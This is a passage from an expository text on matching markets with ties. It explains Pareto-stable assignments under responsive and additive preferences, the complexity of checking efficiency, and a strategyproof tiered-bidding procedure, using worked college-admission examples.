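| Ben | North and South tied |
| Cora | North, South |
| Dev | North only |

Everyone breaks ties alphabetically, so all four students first apply to North, which keeps Ana and Ben. Cora then goes to South, which is left with a free seat. Dev has nowhere else to apply and gets no place.

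This assignment has an improvement chain. Dev takes Ben's seat at North, and Ben moves to the free seat at South. Dev gains a place and South gains a student, while North and Ben are indifferent. North now has Ana and Dev, and South has Ben and Cora. Cora still prefers North, but North would let her replace only Dev, who has no other college to move to. No cycles or chains remain, so the procedure stops.

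The search might instead have found an improvement cycle first, in which Ben and Cora trade places. Cora gets her first choice, North, and South gets Ben, whom it prefers to her. North and Ben are again indifferent. North then has Ana and Cora, and South has Ben and a free seat. Dev could enter North only if Cora went back to South, which she likes less, so the procedure stops here too, with Dev still unplaced.

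Both final assignments are Pareto-stable, but one places four students and the other three. With strict rankings this could not happen, because all stable assignments admit the same students. Pareto-stability does not say which of the two to choose. Nor is it easy to look for the fullest assignment: Chen (2012), in *On Computing Pareto Stable Assignments*, notes that finding a largest stable assignment is NP-hard when there are ties. Erdil and Ergin make their procedure's result definite by fixing the order of the search in advance. (Students may still have a reason to misreport, as Chen and Li point out.)

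In some markets the search is unnecessary. Erdil and Ergin proved that if students have no ties and all colleges break theirs with the same list, such as a single lottery, every assignment that is stable afterwards is Pareto-optimal for the true rankings. A chain is impossible because its last student would have to be indifferent between two colleges. In a cycle, we can leave out any student who would only change seats within her own college, so every remaining student moves to a college she strictly prefers. If that college strictly preferred her to the student she replaces, she and the college would have blocked the original assignment, so the college must be indifferent between the two students. The list must therefore rank the student being replaced above her. Applying this around the whole cycle would rank each student above herself, so no such cycle can exist.

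A common list is not enough when students have ties as well, as the two-firm example shows. It can also rule out some Pareto-stable assignments. Suppose two colleges, each with two seats, rank Ana above Ben, and both students are indifferent between the colleges. Sending one student to each college is Pareto-stable. But if both students break their ties with the same list of colleges, they both end up at the college listed first. Erdil and Ergin left open whether some common lists always lead to a Pareto-stable assignment when colleges have several seats.

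### Students who can hold several places

In some markets, such as those matching students with courses or lenders with borrowers, both sides can have several partners. Three further methods find Pareto-stable assignments in these markets. All three compare sets as Erdil and Ergin do, entry by entry from best to worst, but on both sides of the market.

The first is for markets in which the same two participants can trade more than once, as when a lender makes several loans to one borrower. Chen and Ghosh, in *Algorithms for Pareto Stable Assignment*, observe that improvements still preserve stability in these markets, so one can again start from a stable assignment and keep improving it. Their algorithm groups a participant's trades by how highly the participant ranks the partner, and finds many improvements at once by computing flows through a network. This avoids treating every unit that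 a participant can trade as a separate participant, which would make a market for millions of small loans enormous. The running time depends on the number of participants and not on how much each of them trades, but the guaranteed bound grows with the eighth power of that number.

If a student can hold only one place at each college, the lemma fails. Chen gives an example with three colleges. South has two seats, and North and East have one each. Ben can hold two places, while Ana and Cora can hold one each.

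| Participant | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | North and South tied |
| Ben | North and South tied, then East |
| Cora | South only |
| North | Ana and Ben tied |
| South | Ana, Ben, Cora |
| East | Ben only |

Ana starts at North, Ben at South and East, and Cora at South, which is a stable matching. Ana then trades her place at North for Ben's place at South. South gains because it gets Ana instead of Ben, and everyone else is indifferent or unaffected. But Ben prefers South to East, and South prefers Ben to Cora, so after the trade Ben and South form a blocking pair.

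They had the same preferences before the trade, but could not block because they were already matched with each other. The earlier proof fails here because it relies on each student holding only one place, so that a student who prefers a college to her place at M cannot already be there. A student with two places can already be at a college she prefers to her other one. This problem does not arise in Chen and Ghosh's market, where two participants who already trade with each other can still block by trading more.

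The trade between Ana and Ben is the only Pareto improvement on that starting point, so choosing improvements more carefully would not help. Chen's algorithm instead starts one side with no capacity and adds one place at a time, repairing the assignment after each addition. It keeps the assignment stable and free of improvement cycles, and it never makes anyone on the other side worse off. It then removes any remaining chains while preserving stability. Chen proved that the algorithm always finds a Pareto-stable assignment in polynomial time. In the example, one such assignment gives Ana a place at South and Ben places at North and South. It is not a Pareto improvement on the starting point, because Cora and East lose their matches.

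Kamiyama (2012), in *A New Approach to the Pareto Stable Matching Problem*, gave a different proof, one that doesn't use cycles or chains, that such an assignment exists. His algorithm gives one side as many first choices as possible, then as many second choices as possible, and so on, and afterwards does the same for the other side. Any Pareto improvement would do better by this criterion, so an assignment that does best by it is Pareto-optimal. To make the assignment stable too, the algorithm repeatedly removes pairs that one side still wants but the other has no reason to accept, and then computes a new assignment.

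Course registration at Nanyang Technological University is a market of this kind. Chen and Li ran simulations with three years of registration data and found that allowing ties filled more places and left fewer students without a course. The students had submitted strict rankings, however, so Chen and Li created the ties by dividing each list at random into two or three levels. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how well these levels match students' actual preferences.

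### Exchanges that go uncounted

All these methods need only individual rankings, but they miss some exchanges that every college would welcome. A missing comparison is not a tie, although Chen writes, as do Chen and Ghosh, that someone who cannot compare {1,4} with {2,3} is "equivalently" indifferent between them. Their definitions do not treat it as a tie either, because exchanging one pair for the other does not count as harmless and so cannot be part of a Pareto improvement.

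In the earlier five-student market, Ana, Ben and Cora are indifferent between the colleges. Suppose Ana and Dev are assigned to North, and Cora and Ben to South. Replacing Ana with any other student would give North a lower-ranked student in that seat, and Dev cannot take a seat at South because South ranks both its students above him. There is therefore no improvement cycle, and without a free seat there is no chain either, so Erdil and Ergin's procedure would leave this assignment as it is.

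Yet if North cares most about its weakest student and South about its best, exchanging the two classes is a Pareto improvement. The new assignment would also be stable, because Ana, Ben and Cora would have no reason to move, Dev would have his first choice, and both colleges would still rank Eli last. The procedure misses this exchange because the individual rankings do not show what the colleges care about most.

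Deferred acceptance might reach the better assignment, which both colleges prefer, depending on how the three indifferent students break their ties. If Ana breaks her tie in favour of South, and Ben and Cora break theirs in favour of North, it produces the exchanged classes directly. No further Pareto improvement is then possible under any responsive preferences, because Dev has to stay at South and South already has the best class it can have with him.

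The minimal responsive extension can miss improvements, but every improvement it counts is an improvement under all responsive preferences with the same individual rankings, so a clearinghouse can carry it out without asking the colleges for more information. *A Weakly Group Strategy-Proof and Pareto-Stable Matching Mechanism with Two-Sided Indifferences* (Kawase and Sato, 2026) uses this relationship. Comparing classes by sums of student values that fit a college's ranking preserves every weak and strict comparison in the extension, so an assignment that is Pareto-stable under such sums is also Pareto-stable under the extension. The converse fails because sums can make both North and South prefer the exchange that the extension does not count as an improvement.

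## Why adding up utilities can make a Pareto improvement unstable

Under the minimal responsive extension, any Pareto improvement on a stable assignment is also stable, so a clearinghouse can start with a stable assignment and keep improving it until it is Pareto-stable. Domaniç and colleagues trace this method to Sotomayor, who proposed it for markets in which everyone has one partner. The method can fail when colleges add up utilities, because they then count some exchanges as improvements that are not improvements under the extension, and such an exchange can create a blocking pair.

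### An exchange that one college would undo

Colleges X and Y have two seats each. Five students apply, and the colleges value them as follows:

| College | a | b | c | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 10 | 8 | 7 | unacceptable | 4 |

Students a, b, c and d are indifferent between the two colleges and would rather attend either than have no place. Student s accepts only X.

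Suppose X has b and c, Y has a and d, and s has no place. This assignment is stable because only s could gain by moving, and X ranks both of its students above her.

A Pareto improvement would have to keep a, b, c and d in the four seats, so s would still have no place. The colleges can divide the four students in six ways:

| X's class | Total for X | Y's class | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 16 | {c,d} | 11 |
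| {a,c} | 15 | {b,d} | 12 |
| {a,d} | 12 | {b,c} | 15 |
| {b,c} | 11 | {a,d} | 14 |
| {b,d} | 8 | {a,c} | 17 |
| {c,d} | 7 | {a,b} | 18 |

X starts with a total of 11 and Y with 14. The only other division that gives each college at least as much assigns {a,d} to X and {b,c} to Y. Both totals rise by 1 and no student is worse off, so this is the only Pareto improvement. But X now has d, whom it values at 2, while s, whom it values at 4, still wants to attend X, so X and s form a blocking pair.

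Under the minimal extension, the original assignment has no Pareto improvement. X would give up {b,c} only for {a,b} or {a,c}, and either would leave Y with a worse class than {a,d}. The original assignment is therefore Pareto-stable under the minimal extension, but not when utilities are added up.

In the exchange, X gains 4 by getting a instead of b and loses 3 by getting d instead of c. Its total rises by 1, but its weakest student is now d instead of c, and s ranks between them. Such a trade-off is not an improvement under the extension, which is why improvements under it stay stable.

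If X now replaces d with s, it has {a,s}, worth 14, and Y keeps {b,c}, worth 15. This assignment is Pareto-stable. Only d could gain by moving, and both colleges rank their own students above him. Any Pareto improvement would have to keep s at X, the only college she accepts, and give X a second student worth at least 10. That student can only be a, so no Pareto improvement is possible.

The final assignment is better than the original for both colleges and for s, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because d has lost his place. A clearinghouse that made only Pareto improvements could never reach it from the original. A clearinghouse could instead alternate between making Pareto improvements and removing blocking pairs, but the earlier argument that the process must end would not apply, because it depends on nobody ever becoming worse off.

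The example also weakens Sotomayor's argument for expecting such exchanges, that indifferent people have no reason to refuse. Student d likes X and Y equally, but by moving he would give up a safe place at Y for one at X that he could lose. He should therefore refuse to move if he can foresee what X will do next.

### More comparisons, fewer Pareto-stable assignments

This market has six stable assignments. In three of them, s has no place, X admits two of a, b and c, and Y admits the third along with d. In the other three, d has no place, X admits s and one of a, b and c, and Y admits the other two. All six are Pareto-stable under the minimal extension, but only five are when colleges rank classes by adding up utilities.

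Those five are Pareto-stable under every responsive preference with the same individual rankings. For example, if X has {a,c} and Y has {b,d}, the only class X could like better is {a,b}, which would leave Y with {c,d}. Pareto-stability depends on how the colleges compare whole classes only for the assignment of {b,c} to X and {a,d} to Y. That assignment is Pareto-stable if Y cares most about its best student, since Y would then never give up a.

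Kawase and Sato's observation about sums holds for every complete responsive preference. If an assignment is Pareto-stable under such preferences, it is also Pareto-stable under the minimal extension. This is because any improvement under the minimal extension is also an improvement under every complete responsive preference, since a strict preference in the pairing test means that at least one of the swaps is a strict gain.

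A complete preference ranks the pairs of classes that the extension leaves unranked, and each added comparison can allow further Pareto improvements. These can only remove assignments from the Pareto-stable set, because stability depends only on the rankings of individual students and colleges.

### Students without ties

Neither X nor Y has any ties in its ranking. The trouble comes from the students' ties. In the exchange, a moves from Y to X. If she preferred Y, she would refuse. If she preferred X, she and X would have blocked the original assignment, because X ranks her above both b and c. So she has to be indifferent. The same is true of b and c, who move to Y and whom Y ranks above d. (Student d could strictly prefer X, and the example would still work.)

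This reasoning extends to any market in which students have no ties, even if colleges do. Assume, as Erdil and Ergin do, that no college is indifferent between a student and an empty seat. Let M be a stable assignment, and let N be an assignment that every student and every college likes at least as well. The colleges may have any responsive group preferences. Then:

1. A student who is new to a college at N strictly prefers it to her place at M. She and the college did not block M, so the college ranks her no higher than any student it had at M. If it had a free seat, it also finds her unacceptable.
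2. Now turn the college's class at M into its class at N in small steps, as in the earlier proof about coalitions. No replacement of a departing student by a newcomer makes the class better, and removing or adding anyone left over makes it worse.
3. The college likes its class at N at least as well as its class at M, so none of these steps can have been a loss. It must therefore have gained as many students as it lost, and it must rank each newcomer equally with the student she replaced.

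A Pareto improvement on a stable assignment can only exchange students whom the colleges rank equally. For example, Ana may be at North and prefer South, while Ben is at South and prefers North. If both colleges rank them equally, trading places makes both students better off and leaves the colleges indifferent.

The exchange also passes the pairing test, so the minimal extension counts it as an improvement too, and the new assignment is stable. Therefore, when students have no ties, all responsive preferences with the same individual rankings allow the same Pareto improvements on a stable assignment and yield the same set of Pareto-stable assignments. This holds whether colleges add up utilities, compare classes lexicographically or have preferences that no sum can reproduce. At least one Pareto-stable assignment always exists, because repeated improvement again preserves stability and must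 end.

Erdil and Ergin's result about breaking all colleges' ties with a single lottery therefore holds under every responsive preference, not only under the minimal extension. A clearinghouse that asks students for strict rankings can run one lottery without knowing how colleges compare classes.

### Finding an efficient assignment and checking one

When students rank some colleges equally and colleges add up utilities, checking whether an assignment is Pareto-optimal can be much harder than finding one that is.

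Suppose every student likes all colleges equally and prefers any of them to having no place. Suppose also that every college finds every student acceptable and has enough seats for all of them. Every assignment that places everyone is then stable, because no student can gain by moving. A Pareto improvement is a redistribution of students that raises at least one college's total utility and lowers none.

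The colleges are now like people who divide a set of objects and value each bundle by adding up the values of its contents. Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) study this problem in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*. A Pareto-optimal division is easy to find by giving each object to the person who values it most. This makes the combined total as large as possible, so no redistribution can raise one person's total without lowering someone else's.

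Checking whether a given division is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a Pareto improvement can prove it by adding up the totals, but no fast method can always tell whether one exists unless P = NP.

The problem is hard even with two colleges. Suppose X has one star student, whom X values at 5 and Y values at 5.5. Y has four other students, whom both colleges value at 1, 2, 3 and 4. X will trade the star only for students worth at least 5 in total, and Y will give up students worth at most 5.5. Since the four students' values are whole numbers, the students Y trades must be worth exactly 5. Y can trade the students worth 2 and 3, so the original division was not Pareto-optimal.

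Now suppose Y's other students are worth 3, 3 and 2, and the star is worth 4 to X and 4.5 to Y. Y must give up students worth exactly 4 in exchange for the star, but no group of its students adds up to 4, so there is no improvement. In general, an improvement exists exactly when Y's students can be split into two groups of equal total value. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split this way is a classic hard problem.

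With a fixed number of colleges, the problem is hard only if the utilities can be very large numbers. When they are small whole numbers, an algorithm by Aziz and colleagues goes through the students one at a time, lists every combination of totals the colleges could reach, and then discards each combination that another one improves on.

This shortcut fails when the number of colleges can grow. Checking for an improvement is then hard even if the utilities are small numbers and each college has two students. In the examples that prove this, any improvement also leaves each college with exactly two students, so the result applies to colleges with a quota of two. With one student at each college, the check takes time proportional to the size of the problem. Checking is also hard when colleges use only three different utility values.

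Two kinds of utilities make checking easy:

- **Lexicographic utilities.** A college that gives up a student must get someone at least as good in return, since no number of weaker students can make up for her. The test draws an arrow from each student to every other student whom her college ranks at least as high. An improvement exists exactly when some closed loop of arrows includes a strict preference.
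- **Two utility values.** If every college values each student at either a fixed high number or a fixed low one, an improvement exists exactly when some college with a low-value student could have more high-value students without any other college having fewer. One network-flow computation for each college settles this.

In both cases, if there is an improvement, there is also one that leaves every college with as many students as before, so the tests still work when colleges have quotas.

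In the lexicographic case, checking Pareto-optimality becomes hard again if students can also hold several places. Biró and Csáji (2022), in *Strong core and Pareto-optimal solutions for the multiple partners matching problem*, prove that it is then coNP-complete, though they also give a fast method for finding a Pareto-optimal matching with as many pairs as possible.

Aziz and colleagues also show that improving a division until it is Pareto-optimal is at least as hard as checking whether it already is. If an algorithm could turn any division into a Pareto-optimal one without lowering anyone's total, one could check a division by running the algorithm on it and comparing the totals before and after. The original division was Pareto-optimal exactly when no total went up. So under sums, if a clearinghouse starts with deferred acceptance and then looks for improvements, those improvements may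 be unstable and hard to find.

### Possible and necessary Pareto-optimality

A clearinghouse that knows only how colleges rank individual students can still consider whether an assignment is Pareto-optimal under some utilities that fit those rankings, or under all of them. Aziz and colleagues call these properties possible and necessary Pareto-optimality. They show that both are easy to check when every object has a positive value to everyone.

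An assignment is possibly Pareto-optimal exactly when it passes the loop test for lexicographic utilities. Carrying out a loop with a strict preference replaces each student a college gives up with one at least as good, which is an improvement under any utilities consistent with the colleges' rankings. If there is no such loop, the assignment is Pareto-optimal under lexicographic utilities. In this setting, possible Pareto-optimality is the same as Pareto-optimality under the minimal extension.

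Necessary Pareto-optimality requires a second test. Suppose X has two students and ranks one of Y's students above both. For some utilities, X values her more than its two students together and Y values the two more than her, so both colleges gain if X trades its two students for her. Aziz and colleagues prove that an assignment is necessarily Pareto-optimal exactly when it passes the loop test and allows no trade of this kind.

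If all colleges have the same strict ranking, this condition allows at most one college to have more than one student. If two colleges each had at least two, one would have the best of all these students and the other would have two students who rank below her, so a trade of two for one would be possible. Aziz and colleagues note that such assignments can seem very unfair.

Limited seats make the condition easier to meet, because a college can trade one student for two only if it has a free seat. In the market with five students, X and Y are always full, and five of the six stable assignments are necessarily Pareto-optimal.

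Necessary Pareto-optimality is the same whether we consider only sums or all complete responsive preferences. Suppose some assignment N is a Pareto improvement on M under complete responsive preferences that no sum can reproduce. For each college, the extension either ranks its class at N at least as high as its class at M or leaves the comparison open. In the first case, all utilities that fit the college's ranking also make the class at N worth at least as much. In the second, we can choose utilities that make the class at N worth more. With these utilities, N is also an improvement on M under sums. The same argument works when colleges have quotas and students have preferences of their own.

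But the utilities depend on which two assignments are being compared, and if a preference is not additive, no single choice of utilities reproduces every comparison. So even if a Pareto-stable assignment exists for every choice of utilities, it doesn't follow that one exists for every responsive preference.

### Responsive preferences that are not additive

Domaniç and colleagues prove that a Pareto-stable assignment always exists under the minimal extension and under additive utilities, even when both students' and colleges' rankings contain ties. Neither proof covers colleges whose preferences are complete and responsive but not additive, because the first requires a better class to be at least as good in every seat, and the second adds up the utilities a college assigns to individual students.

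The theorem of Bonifacio and colleagues about strongly stable assignments covers these preferences, but the market with X and Y has no such assignment. Both colleges rank student a first and she is indifferent between them, so whichever college lacks her would gain by taking her, and she would be no worse off.

When students have no ties, the earlier argument shows that a Pareto-stable assignment exists for all responsive preferences. We can also show that one exists when each student likes all the colleges she accepts equally. We first number each college's classes, giving higher numbers to classes it prefers and equal numbers to ties. Such a numbering exists for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many classes, and a class's number need not be the sum of numbers for its students. Among the assignments that send students only to colleges they accept, we then take those with the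 highest total across all colleges and choose one that places as many students as possible.

The chosen assignment is stable. Only a student without a place could want to move. If a college could gain by taking her into a free seat or in place of a current student, its number would rise and no other college's number would change. This cannot happen, because the combined number is already as high as possible. No college has an unacceptable student either, because dropping her would raise its number.

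The assignment is also Pareto-optimal. A Pareto improvement can't lower any college's number, and the sum of those numbers is already at its maximum, so it can't raise one either. It would therefore have to benefit a student, which means giving a place to someone who had none while everyone else kept theirs. This is impossible because the assignment already places as many students as possible. In the market with X and Y, the method chooses {a,s} for X and {b,c} for Y, with a combined number of 29.

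This argument fails when students are indifferent between some colleges but not between others. A student may then form a blocking pair with a college she prefers to her current one. If she moves, her old college loses her, so the combined number can fall even though she and her new college both gain. These proofs don't establish whether a Pareto-stable assignment always exists in such markets when colleges have responsive preferences that are not additive.

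There is always a stable assignment that no other stable assignment Pareto-improves on, because the number of stable assignments is finite and a series of Pareto improvements cannot return to its starting point. This property is weaker than Pareto-stability, which also rules out Pareto improvements that are unstable. In the market with X and Y, when colleges rank classes by adding up utilities, the assignment of {b,c} to X and {a,d} to Y has only one Pareto improvement, which is unstable. The assignment therefore has the weaker property but is not Pareto-stable.

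Once students can hold several places, a Pareto-stable matching may not exist even under additive preferences. Biró and Csáji give an example with five participants on each side, all with strict rankings, lexicographic preferences and room for two partners. The only stable matching matches two participants only with each other and gives each of the other eight its 2nd and 3rd choices. Another matching keeps the first two together and gives each of the eight its 1st and last choices. All eight prefer this because they care most about their best partner, so the only stable matching is not Pareto-optimal.

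The second matching is unstable for the same reason as the exchange between X and Y. The two who were left with each other both have a free place, and each of the eight now has a partner it ranks below one of them. Lexicographic preferences are additive, so the existence result for additive preferences must depend on each student taking only one place.

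## An algorithm for Pareto-stable assignments with additive utilities

When colleges add up students' utilities, a clearinghouse that improves a stable assignment can end up with an unstable one. Domaniç and colleagues avoid this by not breaking students' ties in advance. In their version of deferred acceptance, a student applies at once to all the colleges she likes equally and can move among them while other applications come in. The resulting assignment is Pareto-stable, both under the minimal responsive extension and when colleges compare classes by total utility, and no student can gain by misreporting her preferences.

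Earlier work by Erdil and Ergin, and by the economist Onur Kesten, had shown that when there are ties, no procedure that is strategyproof for the students can always find a stable assignment that is efficient for the students alone. Efficient here means that no other stable assignment is at least as good for every student and better for some. Pareto-stability is a different requirement, because a change counts as an improvement only if it doesn't hurt the colleges either. Domaniç and colleagues note that before their work, nobody knew whether Pareto-stability also conflicted with strategyproofness.

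### Bidding on a whole tier

The procedure resembles an auction without money in which students bid on college seats. A student's bid on a seat is the college's utility for her.

Three things have to be in place before the bidding starts:

- Each college has a utility for each student that fits its ranking, with an empty seat worth zero. All seats at a college have the same utilities, and these must not depend on what the students report.
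- Each student sorts her options into tiers, so that she likes everything in a tier equally. Being unassigned is one of these options. It is worth zero, and each student has her own copy, so nobody can take it from her.
- Each student has a priority number, different from everyone else's. The clearinghouse fixes these numbers in advance.

The procedure then repeats two steps:

1. Pick any student who has no winning bid. She bids on every option in her next tier.
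2. Take all the bids that students have made so far, including those that lost earlier, and decide which bids win which seats. A bid can win only one seat, and a seat can go to only one bid. Choose the combination with the greatest total utility. If several tie, choose one with the most winning bids, and if some still tie, one with the highest total priority.

The procedure stops when every student has a winning bid. This must happen eventually, because a student who has bid on being unassigned can always win that option, which adds a winning bid without reducing utility.

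If students' preferences have no ties, the procedure is ordinary deferred acceptance, in which each bid names one college and the college gives its seats to the bidders it values most. With ties, a student who already has a seat may move to another college in the same tier when someone else bids. She is no worse off, and her move may free a seat for a student whom the first college values more. A college's seats always belong to the same tier, so students don't need to rank them in an artificial order, as they had to when Gale and Sotomayor split colleges into single seats.

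A bid that has lost never wins later. Suppose one did. It would take a seat from the bid that won it before, which would either drop out or take a seat from another bid, and so on. Every other bid in this chain had a seat at the earlier stage, so the same moves were already possible then. They couldn't have improved the earlier combination, and reversing them can't improve the later one, so they must leave the total utility, the number of winning bids and the total priority unchanged. The earlier stage therefore had an equally good combination in which the bid won. This contradicts the bid having lost, because a bid counts as losing only if it wins in none of the best combinations.

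So only a student's latest bid can win, and she never returns to a tier she has left. Domaniç and colleagues also prove that the order in which students bid does not affect which bids win.

### The procedure with five students

In the market with colleges X and Y, students a, b, c and d like both colleges equally, and student s accepts only X. Suppose a, b, c and d bid first. Three of the six ways to divide them between the colleges give the greatest total utility, 27. The same four bids win in all three, so the procedure doesn't have to commit to one division.

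Then s bids on X. The best combination now assigns a and s to X, for a total of 14, and b and c to Y, for a total of 15. The combined total is 29, and no other combination exceeds 27. Student d has lost his seat, so he bids on his next tier, where the only option is to be unassigned, and the procedure stops.

This is the same assignment the colleges reached earlier by making a Pareto improvement and then letting X replace d with s. This time there is no unstable assignment in between for the clearinghouse to repair.

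### Why the result is stable

Suppose a student prefers some college to her final place. She must have bid on that college in an earlier tier and lost. If the college ranked her above one of its students, or had a free seat and found her acceptable, then giving that student's seat or the free seat to her losing bid would raise the total utility. The winning bids have the greatest possible total, so she and the college can't form a blocking pair.

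In this comparison the student has two places at once, one for her old bid and one for her winning bid. This is allowed because step 2 treats a student's bids as if they came from different people. Treating the bids separately also removes the obstacle to the earlier proof based on the colleges' highest combined number. That proof failed when a student's move left her old college worse off, but here her old bid can be tested at the new college without taking her away from her current one.

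The assignment contains no unacceptable matches either. If a college had a student it found unacceptable, dropping her would raise the total. If a student were at a college she liked less than being unassigned, she would have first bid on being unassigned and won.

### Why no Pareto improvement exists

The proof of Pareto-optimality uses a lemma about the colleges' combined utility. Let M be the assignment that the procedure produces. Suppose every student likes another assignment N at least as well as M, and the colleges' combined utility is at least as high at N as at M. Then every student likes the two assignments equally, and the combined utility is the same at both.

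1. Each student's place at N is in the tier where she has her winning bid or in an earlier one. She has already bid on that place, so the procedure could have chosen N from the bids it had.
2. The procedure chose the greatest total, so the total at N cannot be higher than at M. The two are equal.
3. In both assignments, every student has exactly one winning bid, if we count being unassigned. So M and N also have the same number of winning bids and the same total priority, which makes N one of the best combinations by all three criteria.
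4. A bid that has lost wins in none of the best combinations. Each student's place at N must therefore come from her latest bid, so she likes it exactly as well as her place at M.

Now suppose that colleges compare classes by adding up the utilities that the procedure used, and that N is a Pareto improvement on M. No college has a lower total at N, and by the lemma their combined total isn't higher, so every college's total is the same. The lemma also implies that no student gains. Nobody is better off at N, which contradicts the assumption that N is a Pareto improvement.

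The lemma also covers the minimal extension. If a college likes its class at N at least as well under the extension, the two classes pass the pairing test, so the class at N has at least as high a total under any utilities that fit the ranking. By the lemma, the combined totals are equal, so every entry must be exactly as good as its partner, and no college gains.

A Pareto-stable assignment therefore exists whenever colleges compare classes by summing their students' utilities, even if both students and colleges have ties in their rankings. Domaniç and colleagues state their theorem for the minimal extension and note that the procedure can take colleges' own utilities as input, with the same guarantees. Unlike Erdil and Ergin's method, the procedure also works when students or colleges are indifferent between a match and no match.

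The running time grows at most in proportion to n⁴, where n is the total number of students and seats. This matches Erdil and Ergin's bound. The students make at most about n² bids in total, and after each bid a standard method for assignment problems can update the current assignment in about n² steps by finding the best chain of moves. So one can find a Pareto-stable assignment quickly with additive utilities, even though no fast method is known for checking whether an arbitrary assignment is Pareto-optimal.

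### Which utilities should the procedure use?

If a clearinghouse knows only how colleges rank individual students, it has to make up utilities. For X and Y, the rank-based formula described earlier gives these numbers:

| College and utilities | a | b | c | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, true | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| X, from ranks | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y, true | 10 | 8 | 7 | unacceptable | 4 |
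| Y, from ranks | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

With the numbers from ranks, all six stable assignments have a total of 12, and no other assignment has more than 11. All six fill four seats, so the choice between s and d depends on priorities. If s has the lowest priority, she gets no place. That leaves three assignments, in which X has two of a, b and c, and Y has the third along with d. The same bids win in all three, so the procedure may return any of them.

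One of the three gives {b,c} to X and {a,d} to Y. This assignment is Pareto-stable under the minimal extension, as the theorem guarantees for any utilities that fit the rankings. But, as shown earlier, it isn't Pareto-optimal under the true sums. The guarantee for sums holds only for the utilities the procedure used.

A clearinghouse that wants Pareto-optimality under the colleges' summed utilities therefore needs to ask colleges for those utilities, at least when students' preferences have ties. Without ties, all responsive preferences with the same individual rankings give the same Pareto-stable assignments, so any utilities consistent with those rankings work equally well. The choice of utilities can also affect which students are admitted. With the true utilities, s gets a place and d does not, but utilities derived from ranks can reverse this.

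A college can also gain by exaggerating its utilities, even without changing how it compares any two classes. Suppose Y doubles its utilities to 20, 16, 14 and 8. The greatest total is now 45, with {c,s} at X and {a,b} at Y, while the old assignment totals 44. Y therefore gets its two best students instead of its 2nd and 3rd choices. A common scale for all colleges would prevent this rescaling, but no stable procedure can remove every incentive for colleges to lie.

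### What the total does not measure

The procedure adds X's utilities to Y's, although the two have no common unit. The proof doesn't need one, because it uses only the fact that the total rises whenever one college gains and no other college loses. The total is not meant to measure how well the colleges do as a group.

Other rules have this property too. Kawase and Sato show that the clearinghouse can multiply each college's utilities by any positive whole number that it has fixed before students report. It can also let the colleges choose in a fixed order. The first college then keeps all the assignments that give it the best class available from the students' current tiers, the next keeps the best of those for itself, and so on. The result is still Pareto-stable, but it may be a different assignment:

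| Rule | X's class | Y's class | Without a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum of true utilities | {a,s} | {b,c} | d |
| Greatest sum, with Y's utilities doubled | {c,s} | {a,b} | d |
| X chooses first | {a,b} | {c,d} | s |
| Y chooses first | {c,s} | {a,b} | d |

Pareto-stability does not determine how much weight each college gets, so someone has to decide. A clearinghouse that uses the plain sum has chosen equal weights, even if it never discusses the choice.

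Students' preferences come first in the procedure, so it doesn't produce the greatest total value in the whole market. Suppose North values the only applicant at 100 and South values her at 1, but she prefers South. She bids on South, wins a seat there and never bids on North.

### Why a student cannot gain by lying

The proof that the procedure is strategyproof for the students uses thresholds. Suppose all students but one bid until the procedure stops. Each seat's threshold is then the utility that the student left out would need to win the seat by bidding on it alone. If her utility equals the threshold, her priority decides whether she wins. The threshold accounts for any further bids by the students she displaces.

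In the five-student market, the other four students fill all the seats when student d is absent. To win a seat at X, d would have to displace s, whom X values at 4, so the threshold at X is 4. If d instead took a seat at Y, b or c would have to move to X and displace s. Each is worth 2 less at X than at Y, so the threshold at Y is 6. X values d at only 2 and Y values him at only 4, so he wins neither seat.

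Domaniç and colleagues prove that a student wins a seat in the first tier where she meets a seat's threshold. A losing bid doesn't change the thresholds for her later bids, so she doesn't hurt her chances by trying for a better tier first.

The thresholds depend on the colleges' utilities and the other students' preferences, not on her own report, and she can't change her own utilities or priority either. So she in effect faces a fixed list of options, which are the colleges that would take her and remaining unassigned. If she reports truthfully, she gets something from the best tier that has any option on this list. Lying can't get her anything better, because she would still get something from the same list.

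This argument works only if each student takes only one place. If students can hold several places, they are in the same position as colleges with several seats, and Domaniç and colleagues point out that no Pareto-stable procedure can then be strategyproof for even one side of the market.

### How improving afterwards can reward a lie

Erdil and Ergin's method first breaks ties and runs deferred acceptance, and then carries out Pareto improvements. Domaniç and colleagues show with a three-by-three example that this order of work can reward lying. In terms of students and colleges with one seat each, the rankings are:

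| Student | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | North, West, East |
| Ben | East, West, North |
| Cora | East and North tied, then West |

| College | Ranking |
|---|---|
| East | Cora, Ana, Ben |
| North | all three tied |
| West | Cora, Ben, Ana |

Everyone breaks ties in reverse alphabetical order, so Cora applies to North before East, and North ranks Cora first and Ana last. If all three students tell the truth, Ana and Cora apply to North, and Ben applies to East. North rejects Ana, who goes to West. The result is already Pareto-stable, so Ana stays at West, her second choice.

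Suppose Ana instead claims to prefer East to West. After North rejects her, she applies to East, which drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to West. Ana and Cora can then trade places, which is a Pareto improvement. Ana moves to North, her first choice, and East gets its favourite student, while Cora and North are indifferent. The new assignment is the only Pareto-stable one for the reported preferences, so every way of choosing improvements leads to it.

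She gains because her lie puts her in a seat that Cora can take over. When she tells the truth, she goes to West, and Cora has no reason to trade with her.

The procedure with tiers gives Ana the seat at North when she reports truthfully. Cora bids on East and North together, Ana bids on North, and Ben bids on East. Cora is worth more to East than Ben is, and North values everyone equally, so the total is greatest when Cora goes to East and Ana goes to North. Ben then bids on West and gets a seat there. The outcome is the same for any utilities that fit the rankings and for any priorities. Ana's false report would change nothing, because it also puts North first.

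### Groups of students and a market with payments

*Group Strategyproof Pareto-Stable Marriage with Indifferences via the Generalized Assignment Game* (Domaniç, Lam and Plaxton, 2017) proves that, under this procedure, no group of students can misreport their preferences so that every member gets a place she strictly prefers. This is a stronger guarantee than protection against lies by one student, which may still allow several students to gain by lying together.

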